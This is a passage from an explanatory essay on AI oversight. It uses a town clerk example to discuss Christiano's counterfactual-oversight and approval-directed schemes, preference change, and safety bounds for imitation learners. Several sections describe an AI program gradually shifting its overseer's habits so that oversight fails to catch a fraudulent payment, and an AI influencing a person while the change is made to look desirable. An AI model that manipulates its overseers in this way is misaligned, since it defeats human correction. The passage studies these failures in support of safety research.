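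Even if the town could identify the unexposed clerk perfectly, it might not want to copy her. She never learned from the program that one employer's payslips all carry the same serial number, so copying her would mean paying the forgers.

### Asking what a person would have said

Paul Christiano, who took part in the 2021 exchange about query counts, has proposed several schemes in which an AI acts on the judgment of a hypothetical person, some of them in essays on the website Arbital. In the Arbital essay *Human in counterfactual loop*, whenever the system needs human feedback, it randomly decides whether to consult a person, with a probability of perhaps 0.001%. If consulted, she can take hours to answer. Whether or not it consults her, the system acts on its prediction of what she would say if consulted.

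In a town with 5,000 files a year, that would mean one consultation every twenty years. Christiano imagines a person overseeing thousands of machines that share what they learn from her. He also notes that someone who steps in only once a century may have forgotten what she is supposed to do.

The coin removes one kind of bias, because the system can't choose to consult the clerk only about cases it finds difficult. But the coin determines only who gets asked, and everyone who could be asked already lives with the system, so the scheme predicts the clerk as she is now. Christiano mentions a more extreme version, in which the AI predicts what somebody would say if people had trained him as its overseer, although nobody has. Since no such answers exist, the AI must infer them from other evidence about people, and the town couldn't check the prediction directly.

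An earlier scheme, described in Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), starts from a fixed model of one person and defines an AI's goal in terms of what that person would conclude after a great deal of reflection. Christiano said at the time that he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Reflection can change the person, even though the starting model is fixed. In a later essay, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano called the process of reflection in his scheme "truly outlandish". Someone who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that she was living in a simulation. *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* raises a similar worry, that simulated people might gradually become different people whose values no longer reflect the originals'.

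The later essay therefore requires much less. An AI called Arthur takes whichever action its overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly if he considered it at length. Christiano suggests a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, so Hugh's values probably wouldn't change much during that time. But Hugh may already have changed over years of working with Arthur. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that a formal version of such a scheme needs definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection". For the town, defining the operator means choosing a row in the first table.

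### Changes she would approve

The last row of that table depends on how the clerk changed as well as what she does now. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what one's own preferences should be, from preferences about how one's preferences form. Someone may have a prejudice she would rather not have. She may also object to an influence she couldn't detect, even if she likes the result. The clerk would probably approve of having learned about the serial numbers, because she can see why they matter. She would be less pleased to find that she had stopped checking because the program seemed reliable.

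This is difficult to turn into a definition. Suppose the clerk starts by checking 99% of payments, the share falls by 2 points a month, and each month she finds the latest change reasonable in hindsight. After two years she checks 51%. She has approved every step, but she would have been appalled by the result when she started. If only the original clerk's approval counts, the town must again choose a date, with the same risk of locking in her early opinions.

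Asking what she would approve under ideal conditions doesn't fully solve this. Those conditions usually include rational reflection, full information and plenty of time, and Franklin and colleagues point out that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences. Someone else might feel that her true preferences appear in the emotional parts of her life.

There may also be more than one end point. Cole Wyeth, who wants to imitate one person closely enough to emulate her, isn't sure that an individual's values always settle into a unique equilibrium, and guesses that it depends on the environment. Suppose the clerk would gladly take either of two courses, one on fraud and one on hardship, but whichever she takes first might persuade her that the other is a waste of time. Either way, she would change only in ways she approved, but she would decide many files differently depending on which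 course she took. Christiano seems more optimistic, since he writes that his proposed overseers are not stable but their values are.

Records of what the clerk did and how satisfied she was can't show whether a change in her was legitimate. In Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, changing the story while keeping the numbers the same can make the AI's influence on him look desirable. The town therefore needs evidence about how the change happened, such as whether the program gave the clerk a true reason for it. She could also write down in advance what would justify a change. For example, she might accept fewer checks on accounts the fund has paid before, as long as confirmed fraud on them doesn't rise. This takes almost no effort, but it covers only the changes she thought of.

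Of all the versions in the table, this clerk is probably the one most worth copying, and she is also the hardest to identify.

### Disasters that no version of her would cause

If the town's main concern is safety, it may not need to choose. It may be enough that every version of the clerk is very unlikely to cause certain disasters. Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are safe similarly relies on what almost no human would do, not on the habits of a particular one. Theorem 5 serves a similar purpose, though it compares the program with a single fair demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues argue that very unlikely events deserve special attention because, if the demonstrator would never do something, "there might be an arbitrarily good reason for that". They would worry much more about an event whose probability rises from one in a billion to 1% than about one that rises from 1% to 2%.

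The defence can be made precise for the conservative imitator, although the paper doesn't do this. Suppose that, after any history that could arise with the program at work, the clerk would take a disastrous action with probability at most ε. By the single-step inequality behind Theorem 5, the program and the clerk together are at most twice as likely to take that action as she would be alone. Over T decisions, this gives

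$$P(\text{disaster, with the true policy always in the top set})\;\le\;2T\varepsilon.$$

With ε at one in a billion, the bound over ten years of files is one in 10,000. The chance that the true policy drops out of the top set must be added to that, and it was at most 1% with the values of α and the prior weight used earlier. Fairness isn't needed, because the assumption already covers how she acts after the program's decisions.

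That assumption is strong, because it has to hold for every version of the clerk that years of working beside the program could produce. It also has to hold in situations that no single version of her would have created. Suppose that each application gets two checks. The old clerk always checked the bank details first and the income second, and the new clerk checks them in the opposite order. Neither ever pays an applicant whose income she hasn't checked. If a program fitted to the old clerk does the first check and one fitted to the new clerk does the second, both will check the bank details. The income is then certain to go unchecked, which had probability zero under either version of the clerk.

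The bound also covers only disasters that a single decision can cause. It doesn't cover a fund running out of money through thousands of ordinary approvals, none of which would be unlikely under any version of the clerk.

The town can't tell from her files whether ε is small enough. If no disaster occurred in four years, or 20,000 files, the usual 95% upper limit on its probability is 3 in 20,000 per file. Over the next ten years, the bound would be 15, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The town would need some other reason to believe that she would never take the disastrous action, such as a strong understanding of her motives. If the payment system makes the action impossible, the town doesn't need her as a safeguard.

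The defence fails if the changed clerk would allow the disaster. Suppose that before the program arrived, the clerk would have refused any request to send the whole year's money to a new account. For the next three years, every file the program marked as verified turned out to be sound, and she now approves 90% of marked files, whatever the request. If a fraudster gets the mark onto a request for such a transfer, she has a 90% chance of approving it.

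Here ε is 0.9. If the top models agree about her new habit, the program will probably pay without asking. If they disagree, it may ask her, and she will probably approve. The first three theorems still hold, and an audit against her current judgment would probably find nothing wrong. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano writes that with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from something that human oversight would also have missed. This failure is the second kind, but she would have caught it if she had never worked with the program.

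The town could try to prevent this by giving earlier versions of her a veto. Carroll and colleagues propose a similar objective, ParetoUD, which lets the AI follow a policy only if every version of the person would expect it to be at least as good as the AI doing nothing. In several of their examples, including Bob's, doing nothing is the only policy that passes. When that happens, they suggest reconsidering whether to build the system at all.

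The town could create a veto by applying the imitator's minimum rule to versions of the clerk instead of models of her. The old clerk's refusal would stop the program from paying the fraudster, and the file would go to a person. That person would have to be someone the program hasn't influenced, such as a member of the unexposed group, because the changed clerk would approve the payment.

This leaves few files for a person to decide where the versions nearly agree. If, for one kind of application, the old clerk approves 60%, refuses 30% and asks for papers on 10%, and the new one approves 52%, refuses 38% and asks for papers on 10%, a person has to decide 8% of them. Many more files are left where she has learned something. For payslips with the repeated serial number, the old clerk might approve 90% and refuse 10%, while the new one approves 5% and refuses 95%. The program would then pass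 85% of those files to a person until the town decided that the old clerk had been wrong.
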